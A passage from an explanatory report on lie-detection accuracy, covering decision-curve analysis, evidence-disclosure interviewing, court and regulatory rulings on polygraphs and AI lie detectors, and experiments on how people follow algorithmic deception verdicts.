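A net benefit of 40 is worth as much as catching 40 of the 200 liars without keeping any truthful prisoners. If the authority thinks releasing a liar is 19 times as bad as keeping a truthful prisoner, it might as well keep everybody without testing them. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, even the best cut-off is worth only as much as catching 13 liars. The test helps most in the middle row, where the authority's cost threshold equals the base rate and, without the test, the authority would have no reason to prefer keeping everybody to releasing everybody. The AUROC is 0.76 in every row, so the authority could not have learned any of this from it.

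A test can have a good AUROC and still be harmful. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer hears that it is 4% and decides against a biopsy. A detective whose software understated the probability of a lie would be misled in the same way.

Net benefit depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is, and a researcher seldom knows either for the people who will use her test. She can publish the two error rates at many thresholds and draw the net-benefit curve for several base rates.

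### Who sets the costs?

One might object that psychologists should not decide how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent person. Medical researchers broadly accept a similar point about their own field. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), by Vickers and his co-authors, calls the exchange rate between benefits and harms a clinical judgement. The 2016 meta-analysis of content analysis similarly leaves the courts to decide whether the method is valid enough and how much weight to give it.

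But the objection is a reason to report many thresholds rather than to leave out how bad each error is. A single accuracy figure already weighs the two errors, because it counts them as equally bad. The decision-maker has to choose a threshold. As Vickers and colleagues point out, a doctor who doesn't know whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use the prediction. A decision curve shows results across a range of thresholds, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one for the decision-maker.

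She still has to decide which part of the curve to discuss. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues plot the curve only up to a threshold of 20%, because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before having a biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) is more open about this choice. It shows thresholds from 5% to 95% but states in advance that only 5% to 30% are relevant to the decision.

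The comparison with medicine is weakest on who is harmed by errors. The same patient would suffer from an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer, so he can weigh one against the other. In a criminal case, a false positive harms the wrongly convicted defendant and a false negative harms the next victim, so neither can weigh the two harms on behalf of both. Some people would also refuse to accept more wrongful convictions in exchange for any reduction in wrongful acquittals. For them, the threshold for conviction is close to 100%, and no existing lie-detection method has any net benefit at that threshold. Legislatures and courts have more authority to settle such questions than a researcher or a single detective.

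### Looking for contradictions instead

Brennen and Magnussen would rather not use lie-detection verdicts, partly because nobody can say how few verifiable details indicate a lie. But if a suspect says he spent the evening at home and a camera filmed him at the railway station, a court can see the contradiction for itself. On this view, a detective who suspects a lie should look for facts that would contradict or confirm the statement.

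Psychologists have developed this idea into an interviewing method called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer asks for a free account before revealing what the police know. A guilty suspect often leaves out or denies anything incriminating. The interviewer then discloses the evidence in steps, from vague to precise. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2022 review, the interviewer first mentions information that the suspect recently visited the central station. She later tells him that a camera filmed him collecting a package from a deposit box there, and at what time. If he has denied being at the station, he must now change his story or contradict the footage.

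This method has done better in experiments than most methods of judging lies. In Sweden in 2006, Maria Hartwig and colleagues had police recruits interview mock suspects. Recruits who used the method judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those who relied on their own skills. A "lie" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 from the first group and 1.3 from the second. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2020), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and did so more when the interviewer disclosed it late or gradually than at the start. *Detecting truth in suspect interviews*, an experiment with 42 high school students, examined contradictions alongside content analysis criteria. Contradictions remained a useful cue whether disclosure was early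 or gradual and whether the delay was shorter or longer.

This evidence comes largely from mock crimes and small studies. Oleszkiewicz and Watson saw signs that the smaller studies had inflated some of the effects, and they urge considerable caution about how large the effects are. Some guilty suspects may also avoid contradicting the evidence against them. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* describes an experiment in which Luke and colleagues told mock suspects that the interviewer might have camera footage. The guilty ones tended either to deny everything or to describe accurately much of what they had done without admitting guilt. Those who gave accurate accounts would have left the interviewer little to contradict.

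Innocent people also contradict the evidence, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. A contradiction is also not independent of the evidence it contradicts. If the footage shows the suspect at the station, the prosecutor already has proof that he was there. His denial adds only evidence that he wanted to hide this, and an innocent man might want to hide it too.

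The method also needs evidence, so an interviewer with a case file and one suspect can use it, but a border guard with a queue of travellers cannot. That evidence must be correct. If an eyewitness mistakenly places an innocent man at the station, he will contradict her by telling the truth, and the interviewer may take that for a lie. According to *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, a 2021 study of police interviewers, researchers had apparently never examined what happens when interviewers unknowingly present wrong information. In *Proximity based evidence disclosure*, Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones propose training interviewers to disclose evidence in a way that also tests its reliability. They think this can make interviewers more willing to seek clarification and may help defence lawyers see how an interviewer tried to check the evidence.

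## What have courts, supervising authorities and regulators required of lie-detection results?

Few of the courts and agencies that have ruled on lie detection knew how often the method was wrong. Some refused to consider the results for that reason. Others accept the results but limit what an official may do with them. The European Union will require the makers of some tools to declare the tools' accuracy.

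### Error rates in American courts

One of the best-known American rules on scientific evidence comes from a lie-detection case. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court in Washington refused to admit the result of a deception test based on systolic blood pressure, a crude forerunner of the polygraph, because physiologists and psychologists had not yet generally accepted the test. For the next 70 years, most American courts asked whether the relevant scientists generally accepted a new method before letting a jury hear evidence based on it.

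In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that rule in the federal courts. Two families had blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had refused to hear their experts. Justice Blackmun wrote that a trial judge must decide whether an expert's method is scientifically valid and whether it applies to the facts of the case. The judge should ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how widely they accept it. For a particular technique, the judge should ordinarily also consider "the known or potential rate of error" and any standards that control how experts use it.

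Blackmun did not say how low the error rate must be or which kind of error he meant. The kind matters for a lie detector because the two error rates can differ widely. At its stricter threshold, the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph wrongly fails only about 0.4% of truthful people but passes 80% of liars. A prosecutor with a failed test could truthfully cite an error rate of about 0.4%. A judge deciding whether to admit a test that the defendant passed would also need to know that 80% of liars pass.

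Blackmun also warned that a method can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. The phases of the moon can show whether a night was dark, but not whether somebody was likely to behave irrationally then. Similarly, an error rate measured on relaxed volunteers may not apply to a frightened suspect. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that judges should do some screening but doubted that they should become "amateur scientists". Blackmun had more confidence in judges and expected cross-examination to expose weak evidence that got through. Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, has since become stricter. Since December 2023 it has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that the expert's method is more likely than not to be reliable and to have been reliably applied.

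### A test that the defendant passed

Five years after *Daubert*, the Supreme Court considered a polygraph case in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman, was working as an informant for Air Force drug investigators. In April 1992 he gave them a urine sample and, before the result came back, took a polygraph test with one of their examiners. He denied having used illegal drugs since joining the Air Force, and the examiner saw no sign of deception. The urine sample contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said that he had never knowingly taken the drug and asked to present the polygraph result as evidence. The judge refused because Military Rule of Evidence 707 bars all polygraph evidence, and the court-martial convicted him.

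Eight of the nine justices held that the ban did not violate Scheffer's constitutional right to present a defence. The accuracy estimates before them ranged from little better than chance in field studies to about 87% in laboratory studies, and Scheffer's lawyers claimed more than 90%. Justice Thomas concluded that scientists had reached no consensus on accuracy, and that nobody could know whether the examiner was right in a particular case.

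The range of accuracy estimates was wide enough to decide the case. Suppose a member of the court-martial was 90% sure of Scheffer's guilt after hearing about the urine sample. If the polygraph is right 90% of the time about both liars and truthful people, learning that he passed should lower this to 50%. If it is right 70% of the time, the figure Justice Stevens took from the critics' own studies, the probability falls only to 79%. If the polygraph is no better than a coin toss, the probability stays at 90%. The justices had to decide only whether the President, who sets the rules of evidence for military courts, could reasonably exclude a test whose accuracy was so uncertain, so they did not have to choose between these estimates.

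As a second reason, Thomas and three other justices argued that jurors might defer to polygraph evidence instead of deciding for themselves whom to believe. The other four justices in the majority rejected this argument. Writing for them, Justice Kennedy doubted that a complete ban was wise. He and Stevens, who dissented, also thought it inconsistent for the government to rely on polygraphs for vital security decisions while arguing in court that they were inaccurate. Thomas replied that uses outside court have less severe consequences than a criminal trial. Different consequences can justify different uses, but a failed test is also far more likely to be wrong in security screening than in a criminal case.

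Stevens also argued that a passed polygraph test is more reliable than a failed one because, in studies, polygraph tests had mistaken innocent people for guilty ones more often than the reverse. Suppose a test fails 30% of truthful people and passes 10% of liars. Truthful people are then seven times as likely as liars to pass, but liars are only three times as likely as truthful people to fail. Stevens is right if the actual error rates follow this pattern.

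However, a defendant who arranges his own tests can take several in private and report only the one he passes. If defendants take up to three tests each, and the results are independent, 27% of liars will pass at least once, and the likelihood ratio of a reported pass drops from 7 to 3.6. Scheffer could not do this because his examiner worked for the investigators.

### What the states allow

When the Supreme Court decided Scheffer's case, most states excluded polygraph evidence altogether, and only New Mexico generally admitted it without requiring both sides to agree in advance. In a 2026 commentary in Hindustan Times, *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a former CIA officer writes that only a handful of states, such as Georgia, Arizona and California, permit polygraph evidence even under limited conditions, typically requiring both parties to agree and a judge to approve.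 The article is not a legal survey and does not mention New Mexico. An agreement between the parties settles who bears the risk of a wrong result, but it doesn't make the result more likely to be right.

New Mexico still admits polygraph results under its Rule 11-707. In *Lee v. Martinez* (2004), the state's supreme court reviewed the evidence, including the National Research Council's report, and decided that the comparison question test was reliable enough to admit. The rule requires minimum training for examiners, among other conditions. Anyone who wants to use a result must also give the other side the charts, the recording and a list of any earlier polygraph tests the person took on the same matter, which would reveal any the person had failed before passing.

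### How the Department of Energy changed its screening

The US Department of Energy, which manages the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening employees with the polygraph in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department first tested about 800 people. Its secretary, Bill Richardson, thought that was enough, but Congress twice extended the programme, until more than 20,000 people could have been required to take the test. In 2001 Congress told the department to design a new programme that took account of a report the National Research Council was then preparing.

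That report, published in October 2002, concluded that polygraph screening forced the department to choose between falsely accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. Six months later, the department proposed to keep its programme anyway, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Most public comments were critical. Managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment, and two leading senators on the energy committee objected.

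In January 2005 the Department of Energy withdrew this plan and published another. In its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005), officials wrote that the ratio of true positives to false positives was very important in judging a screening test. They admitted that they did not know the ratio but found the National Research Council's concerns "compelling". They also argued that false positives harm national security as well as the people accused, because investigators waste time on them and the country may lose scientists it cannot easily replace.

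The department proposed to reduce mandatory screening to about 4,500 people, chosen mainly because they had regular access to the most sensitive information. Nobody would lose access or suffer any other penalty solely because of a polygraph result. Officials compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which investigators check without assuming it is true.

The comparison is reasonable, but it relies mostly on the investigation to tell spies from innocent employees. If one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy, investigators have to look into 199 innocent people to find him. They may then be unable to tell a careful spy from an innocent employee, since they will find no evidence against either. As with the Webster commission's proposal for the FBI, testing fewer people would not by itself make a failed result more reliable.

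Only one of the ten sources that sent comments supported the department's reliance on the polygraph. Some wanted to abandon polygraph testing completely. The department replied that Congress had ordered it to adopt new polygraph rules, so it could not simply abolish the tests. But the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), the final version, went further than the proposal and ended general screening without a specific cause. The department would require a polygraph test in five situations:

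- a counterintelligence review of an employee or applicant raises questions about foreign connections;
- an employee is to work on activities involving another agency that requires a test for access;
- an employee is to move to another agency that asks for a test;
- the department selects an employee at random;
- the department is investigating a specific incident.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 employees in 2006 and 2007.

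A foreign connection or a specific incident can make a failed test more informative, because it gives the department a reason for suspicion before the test. For example, the Hindustan Times commentary cites a report that in August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff to find out who had leaked information to the press. Suppose that one of the 50 was responsible, and that the test was as accurate as the hypothetical polygraph at its looser threshold. About eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would have an 80% chance of failing, so a person who failed would have about a 9% chance of being the leaker. That is a poor basis for an accusation, but it is far higher than the 0.5% for employees nobody has reason to suspect.

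Random tests do not have this advantage. The department defended them as a deterrent, since the National Research Council had suggested that unpredictable tests probably deter people more than tests at fixed intervals. A random test can deter a spy who overestimates the polygraph, but a failed test is as likely to be a false positive as it was under the old programme.

The false positives that influenced the department were calculated rather than counted in actual tests. The National Research Council noticed that examiners found a significant reaction in few of the department's polygraph tests. It inferred that they were in effect using a "friendly" threshold, at which they would wrongly accuse few people but miss most spies. The department may therefore have had fewer false positives than the published examples suggest and, if it had any spies, may have missed more of them. The calculations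 alone did not change the policy, since the department first responded to them by keeping the old programme.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on use of polygraph examination results* still bars the department from penalising an employee, or recommending that he be denied access, solely because a test showed a "significant response" or left the examiner with "no opinion". Without the rule on "no opinion", officials could treat an unclear result as a failure. The department also may not use either result in place of any other investigation that the rules require. Under the Code's *Covered persons subject to a CI evaluation and polygraph*, however, an employee who refuses a test about a specific incident normally loses access to the protected classified material, even though failing the test would not be enough by itself to remove his access. Neither provision requires the examiner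 to tell the deciding official how often truthful people fail.

### Germany's two rulings

In 1954 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, held that polygraph tests violated an accused person's dignity even if the person agreed to take one. In December 1998 it dropped that objection for voluntary tests and considered whether they worked.

After hearing scientific experts, a German court decided that the comparison question test was "completely unsuitable" as evidence, which means that a trial court may refuse to hear it even if the defendant asks. The judges reasoned that no known bodily reaction is specific to lying, and the high hit rates in published studies did not persuade them otherwise. They also rejected the concealed information test, at least by the time of the trial, because an innocent defendant will usually have learned the details of the crime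 from the case against him. The court confirmed its position in 2010.

"Completely unsuitable" is a strong description, because a test that liars fail twice as often as truthful people still provides some evidence, though not much. The judges' reasoning is more convincing if it means that nobody could establish the likelihood ratio for a real defendant than if it means that the ratio is 1, so that the test provides no evidence.

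In July 1999 the same court set standards for experts who use content analysis. German courts often consult these experts about allegations of sexual abuse, where the accuser's statement may be the only substantial evidence. The court told them to begin by assuming that the statement is untrue, which it called the null hypothesis. An expert may abandon this assumption only when it no longer fits her findings. She has to test each specific way in which this statement could be false, for instance that the witness invented the story or that somebody suggested it to a child. Her report must explain her steps clearly enough for the judges to check her reasoning.

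The null hypothesis is a method of reasoning and does not mean that most accusers lie. A judge also cannot use it to work out how much the expert's conclusion is worth. At the compromise threshold from the meta-analysis of content analysis, the method wrongly rejects 30% of true accusations and accepts 30% of false ones. If the expert accepts a statement at that threshold, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.3, whatever she assumed at the start. Her starting assumption helps only if it makes her demand stronger evidence before she accepts a statement. She would then accept fewer false accusations, but also fewer true ones.

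The court did not ask experts to report error rates. It recognised that each criterion is only slightly better than chance, but thought that all of them together could be considerably stronger evidence. Later research partly supports this, since the pooled effect of content analysis is larger than the average effect of a single criterion. But the judges were more lenient than they had been seven months earlier, when they dismissed the polygraph despite the hit rates claimed for it. They now accepted a method that later studies found to be right about 70% of the time at best.

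### Testing offenders after release in England and Wales

Parliament has given the polygraph a different role in England and Wales. Many prisoners there serve the last part of their sentence in the community "on licence", supervised by a probation officer and subject to conditions. The Offender Management Act 2007 allows regular polygraph tests to be one of these conditions. It originally covered adults who had committed serious sexual offences, and in 2021 Parliament extended it to terrorist offenders and some perpetrators of domestic abuse. The tests are meant to check whether offenders are keeping to their other conditions and to help officers supervise them, and do not determine whether someone leaves prison.

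Section 30 of the Act prevents prosecutors from using an offender's bodily reactions during the test, or anything he said in the session, as evidence against him in a criminal case. But if he admits that he has been contacting children, for example, probation officers can tighten his conditions, alert the police or have him recalled to prison. The police can then look for other evidence, which a prosecutor may use. Under government policy, probation officers may not recall someone merely because he failed the test.

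This arrangement gives an admission much more weight than a polygraph result, and the official research has also focused on admissions. In a 2012 evaluation for the Ministry of Justice, Theresa Gannon and her colleagues compared sexual offenders in a Midlands pilot scheme, who had to take polygraph tests, with similar offenders elsewhere who did not. The main outcome was whether an offender disclosed something that mattered for his treatment, supervision or level of risk. About three quarters of the tested group did so, compared with about half of the others. The researchers had not assigned offenders to the groups at random, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

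Even if the tests caused the whole difference, the study could not show how accurately they detect lies, because nobody knew independently which offenders were lying. Offenders can disclose more because they believe the polygraph works, even if it doesn't. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Research Council made the same distinction about security screening, where deterrence and admissions come from what people believe about the test.

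Suppose that 100 offenders are each hiding a breach of their conditions, and that the prospect of a test leads 40 of them to admit it. Their supervisors have learned something useful, but they would have learned it even if the test did not work. The other 60 then take the test. If it is no better than tossing a coin, 30 of them pass, and a supervisor who trusts the result may watch them less closely. A count of disclosures would include the 40 admissions but omit the 30 offenders who wrongly passed.

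Recall and reoffending rates would not settle the matter either. Recalls may rise because officers hear about more breaches, or fall because offenders behave better when they expect a test. A lower reoffending rate would be a good reason to continue the scheme, but an officer still would not know what to conclude when a particular man passes.

### The EU's AI Act and iBorderCtrl

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses accuracy most directly. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if police, border or asylum authorities use them "as polygraphs or similar tools". The Act neither bans nor authorises these systems, so an authority may use one only if other EU or national law permits it. Since the rules concern AI systems, they would not apply to an examiner who reads a conventional polygraph chart herself.

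Articles 13 and 15 require the provider of a high-risk system to design it to be appropriately accurate and to declare its accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force and postponed the high-risk rules. The new date for lie-detection tools of this kind is 2 December 2027.

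The Act leaves the choice of metric largely to the provider. According to its developers, iBorderCtrl, the lie detector for border crossings, caught about 74% of lies and correctly passed about 76% of truths. A provider with the same results could declare a balanced accuracy of 75%, which is the average of the two rates. A system that caught 95% of lies but wrongly flagged 45% of truthful travellers would have the same balanced accuracy. A border authority therefore needs both rates and some idea of how the provider measured them. iBorderCtrl's rates came from only 32 people playing roles.

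Travellers and their lawyers may never see the declared figures. Providers have to give the instructions to the authority that uses the system, but they don't have to publish them. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems, but the entries for police, migration and border control will go into a section that the public cannot read.

Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued the EU agency that managed the iBorderCtrl project's funding because it had refused to release documents about the project, including its ethical and legal assessments. In 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the agency to reconsider part of its refusal but allowed it to withhold other material to protect the commercial interests of the companies and institutes involved. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

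## How do people act on a lie-detection result once they are given it?

A border authority can know both error rates of its lie detector and still make poor decisions, because its officers may ignore the alarms or trust them too much. Researchers have studied this by showing volunteers an algorithm's verdict on a statement and recording whether they accept it. The volunteers usually did worse than the algorithm alone, mostly because they were reluctant to call anyone a liar.

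### Making accusations easier

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, collected true and false statements from 768 people about their plans for the weekend. They used the statements to train a classifier based on BERT, a language model from Google. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements. They then asked 2,040 other volunteers to judge one statement each, with a £0.50 bonus for a correct answer. These judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Nobody told them how accurate the algorithm was.

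The researchers randomly divided the judges into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, one saw the algorithm's prediction automatically, and one could buy the prediction for £0.05. The fourth group could also ask for the prediction but never received it. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Lies called lies (of 255) | Truths called lies (of 255) | Correct judgements |
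|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Prediction shown to everyone | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Prediction for sale | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Algorithm alone | 206 | 120 | 67% |

Without help, the judges accused only 19% of the writers, and most of those accusations were wrong. When everyone saw the prediction, the judges caught 54 more lies and made only three more false accusations. When they had to buy it, they caught 43 more lies but made 21 more false accusations. The total number of accusations was almost the same in both groups, so a study that reported only the accusation rate would have missed this difference. (It may be partly luck, since the groups were not very large.)

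About 31% of the judges who could buy the algorithm's prediction did so, and they followed it closely. When the algorithm predicted a lie, 85% of the buyers made an accusation, compared with 40% of the judges who were shown the prediction without asking for it. When it predicted that a statement was true, 94% of the buyers and 87% of the other group agreed.

The buyers might have been more willing to accuse people in the first place. The fourth group helps to check this. Judges who asked for a prediction but did not get it made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not ask. The gap just missed statistical significance, so the two kinds of judges may differ somewhat, but the gap is much too small to explain the 85%. Judges were more likely to ask for the prediction if they thought the algorithm was better than the average person.

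Refusing to follow a "lie" prediction was not necessarily a mistake. With half of the statements false, a "lie" prediction was right 63% of the time. Under the cost rule, a judge should make the accusation unless she thinks a false accusation is more than 1.7 times as bad as a missed lie. Many people would think it is. But these judges could not have weighed the costs properly, because they didn't know how often the prediction was right.

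### Overruling the machine

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) let people correct an algorithm's estimate. They trained a classifier on statements about people's plans for the coming week and tested it on 327 new ones. 586 volunteers rated 325 of these with a slider that ran from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For one group, the slider started in the middle. For the other two, it started at the classifier's estimate, and one group could move it freely while the other could move it by at most 10 points. Each statement received about three ratings, which the researchers averaged.

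| | Lies caught | Truths wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76% | 40% | 69% | 1.9 |
| People alone | 24% | 22% | 50% | 1.1 |
| People free to overrule it | 25% | 24% | 51% | 1.0 |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 26% | 67% | 2.3 |

When people could overrule the classifier, their final judgements kept almost none of the information in its verdicts. They agreed with the classifier 47% of the time, no more often than those of people who had never seen its estimate.

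Kleinberg and Verschuere concluded that the 10-point adjustments did not help either, since accuracy did not rise. But with these adjustments, the volunteers flagged far fewer truthful people and missed more lies, while the AUROC stayed almost the same (0.74, compared with 0.75 for the classifier alone). An authority that worries most about accusing honest people might prefer the adjusted verdicts, but raising the classifier's threshold would have a similar effect without paying anyone to review the statements.

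People often propose using the classifier's result in clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a person. On the 180 statements that the classifier gave a 40% to 60% chance of being lies, it was right 62% of the time, and people free to overrule it were right 55% of the time. But these reviewers had only the text. If someone says he is going to his brother's wedding, a reviewer who can phone the brother has evidence that the classifier lacks.

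### Confidence and timing

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested whether people would follow an accurate algorithm if they knew it was accurate. They told half of their 373 volunteers that an invented AI was 54% accurate and the others that it was 89% accurate, and made its verdicts right about that often. Each verdict came with a score from −50 (a confident "lie") to 50 (a confident "truth"), and the volunteers gave their own answers on the same scale.

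People with the better AI reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for those with the weaker one. But the better AI alone would have reached 0.90. On average, people moved its "lie" scores 17 points towards "truth", and its "truth" scores only 3 points towards "lie".

Participants also departed further from a "lie" verdict when the AI was more confident, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as an aversion to confident accusations. Averaging could explain part of this. Someone with no opinion who answers halfway between zero and the AI's score will depart from a score of −10 by 5 points and from a score of −46 by 23, even without such an aversion. Averaging cannot explain all of it, because the departures did not grow in the same way for "truth" verdicts.

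The experimenters assigned the confidence scores at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Volunteers who especially distrusted confident verdicts therefore lost less than they would have with a well-calibrated detector. At the end, 52 of the 493 recruits failed to pick the accuracy figure out of six options, and the researchers excluded them.

When people see the verdict also matters. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, used clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk, then each secretly chooses to split or steal a prize, which averaged more than £13,000. Almost all of them say they will split, but 46% try to steal. Volunteers watched 20 clips and predicted what the contestants would do. An algorithm flagged two contestants as very likely to steal and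 two as very likely to split.

Volunteers who saw the flag before the clip relied on it much more than those who saw it afterwards, and only the first group became significantly more accurate. People who saw the flag afterwards said they had mostly trusted their own impressions. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs.

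If that is the explanation, showing the result first has a drawback. A detective who already knows that a suspect failed a test may hear an ordinary hesitation as evasive and count that impression as further evidence, even though it came from the test result. She will follow the test more closely but become too confident in its result.

### Chatbots as advisers

People can now ask a chatbot whether an email looks dishonest, but researchers have mostly tested how well chatbots judge lies rather than what people do with the answer. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes tests of earlier chatbots, including Google's Bard, which called almost every statement true even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports on a study led by Michigan State University in which AI models playing human roles often mistook truths for lies and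 were less accurate than people.

A chatbot that calls every statement true gives no evidence about any of them. People might still find it reassuring, since 87% of the judges who automatically saw a "truth" prediction from von Schenk's algorithm accepted it. The closest evidence is a study of fake news, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2026), which found that students trying to detect AI-generated news relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers. It is unknown whether they would also accept ChatGPT's judgment that a colleague was lying.

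### Telling people how common lies are

A person who knows that 80% of speakers are lying, but not which ones, will be right most often if she calls every statement a lie. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told raters that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers they were about to see would be truthful. The raters indicated whether they believed each speaker as they listened, then gave a final verdict. The stated figure influenced them early on, but the longer they listened, the more they all leaned towards belief. In their final verdicts, raters who expected mostly truths believed too many speakers, while those who expected mostly lies did not lean towards disbelief. Von Schenk's judges similarly accused only 19% of the writers after learning that half of the statements were lies.

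People also bring their own estimates of how common lying is. Helm (2023), in *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports*, asked 200 British adults what share of rape and child sexual assault allegations are false. Their average answers were 14.5% for rape and 13.7% for child sexual assault. Helm cites research that puts the figures at 2% to 10% for rape and 4% to 8% for child sexual assault, though nobody can measure either precisely, because an allegation that the police cannot prove may still be true.

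In a second experiment, 340 people read testimony from a girl who accused her teacher of sexual assault and from the teacher, who denied it. Before reading, some learned that 4–8% of such allegations are thought to be false, and others learned the equivalent figure, that 92–96% are thought to be true. A control group received no figure.

People who read the "true" wording had more than twice the control group's odds of finding the teacher guilty. The "false" wording did not significantly change verdicts, but it made people rate the teacher's testimony as more honest and accurate. Yet the control group thought that 30% of such allegations were false, so either wording should have made readers more inclined to believe the girl. Helm argues that people remember the gist of a figure, such as "some allegations are false", and use that instead of the number.

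When asked afterwards what share of allegations are false, the group with the "false" wording said 8% on average and the group with the "true" wording said 14%. Answers in the second group varied widely. If about one in ten people in that group had mistakenly given the share of true allegations, answering 94% instead of 6%, the average and the spread would both be close to what Helm reported. The experiment used one short written case without jury discussion, so the effect on a real verdict could be smaller.

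### One result written three ways

Suppose that a polygraph test catches 85% of liars and wrongly fails 15% of truthful people, and that 10% of the people who take it are lying. When someone fails, the examiner could write any of the following:

- The test is 85% accurate.
- A failed test is about six times as probable if the person is lying as if he is telling the truth.
- Of every 1,000 people we test, about 100 are lying, and 85 of them fail. Of the 900 who are truthful, 135 fail.

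All three are correct. The probability that this person lied is 85 out of 220, or 39%, if nothing else is known about him.

Many readers will take "85% accurate" to mean that a person the test flags as lying is 85% likely to be lying. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard hospitals a similar question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. The most common answer was that 95% of people who test positive have the disease. Only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer, which is about 2%. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors are truthful people judged to be lying and how many are liars judged to be truthful.

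A reader given the likelihood ratio may commit the prosecutor's fallacy and put the probability of a lie at 86%. Other readers may give the ratio too little weight, especially if the examiner reports it in words rather than as a number. Using the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, the examiner would call a failed test only "slightly more probable" if the person lied than if they told the truth.

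Martire, Kemp and colleagues tested such wording in 2014 with 404 people who read about a burglary trial. Earlier research had found that people sometimes take weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence. In this experiment, readers were least prone to that error when the expert gave a numerical ratio, which also came closest to conveying the strength the expert intended. But people do not always respond to the strength that a number expresses. In 2015 Thompson and Newman gave 541 people DNA or shoeprint evidence. The strength of the DNA evidence affected verdicts however the expert expressed it. The strength of the shoeprint evidence affected them only when the expert stated the chance of a coincidental match, not when she gave a likelihood ratio or its verbal equivalent.

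Psychologists call counts like those in the third version natural frequencies. These counts make the calculation easier because the reader only has to compare the 85 liars who fail with the 135 truthful people who fail. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that about 24% of people solved such problems correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities.

Counts can mislead people in other ways. Readers may think the examiner counted the 100 liars, when that number may be a guess. A detective may apply the 39% to a suspect caught on camera at the scene, although he is not typical of the 1,000. A defence lawyer could argue that the test is worthless because most people who fail it are truthful, even though failing raised the probability of a lie from 10% to 39%. Experiments on these formats have mainly used medical tests and forensic traces, so they can only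 suggest how people would read a polygraph report.

### Volunteers and officials

Most of the people in the lie-detection experiments were online volunteers who judged strangers and had at most a small bonus at stake. Loconte's volunteers earned nothing extra for being right. The *Golden Balls* contestants had thousands of pounds to lose, but the people judging them had no such money at stake. A police officer faces much larger consequences, may use the same tool hundreds of times, and may start out more suspicious than a volunteer, so she could follow a "lie" verdict more readily than these experiments suggest.

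Most studies of real officials concern kinds of prediction other than lie detection. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on judges who received an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a convicted person would reoffend. The judges changed some of their sentences, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In another study, restaurant inspectors made their own rankings of restaurants, then saw an algorithm's ranking and largely ignored it.

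A probation service that already uses polygraph tests could test how the results affect officers' decisions by showing them to a random half of its officers for a limited time. It could then compare how often the two groups tightened offenders' conditions, and whether later evidence showed that those offenders had broken their conditions. Where the rules forbid officers to recall someone for failing a test, withholding the result for a while would probably do little harm. The service would have to look for breaches equally hard in both groups, because otherwise the officers who saw a failed test would find more breaches by searching more.

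## How well do lie detectors for AI models work, and how sure are the labels they are tested on?

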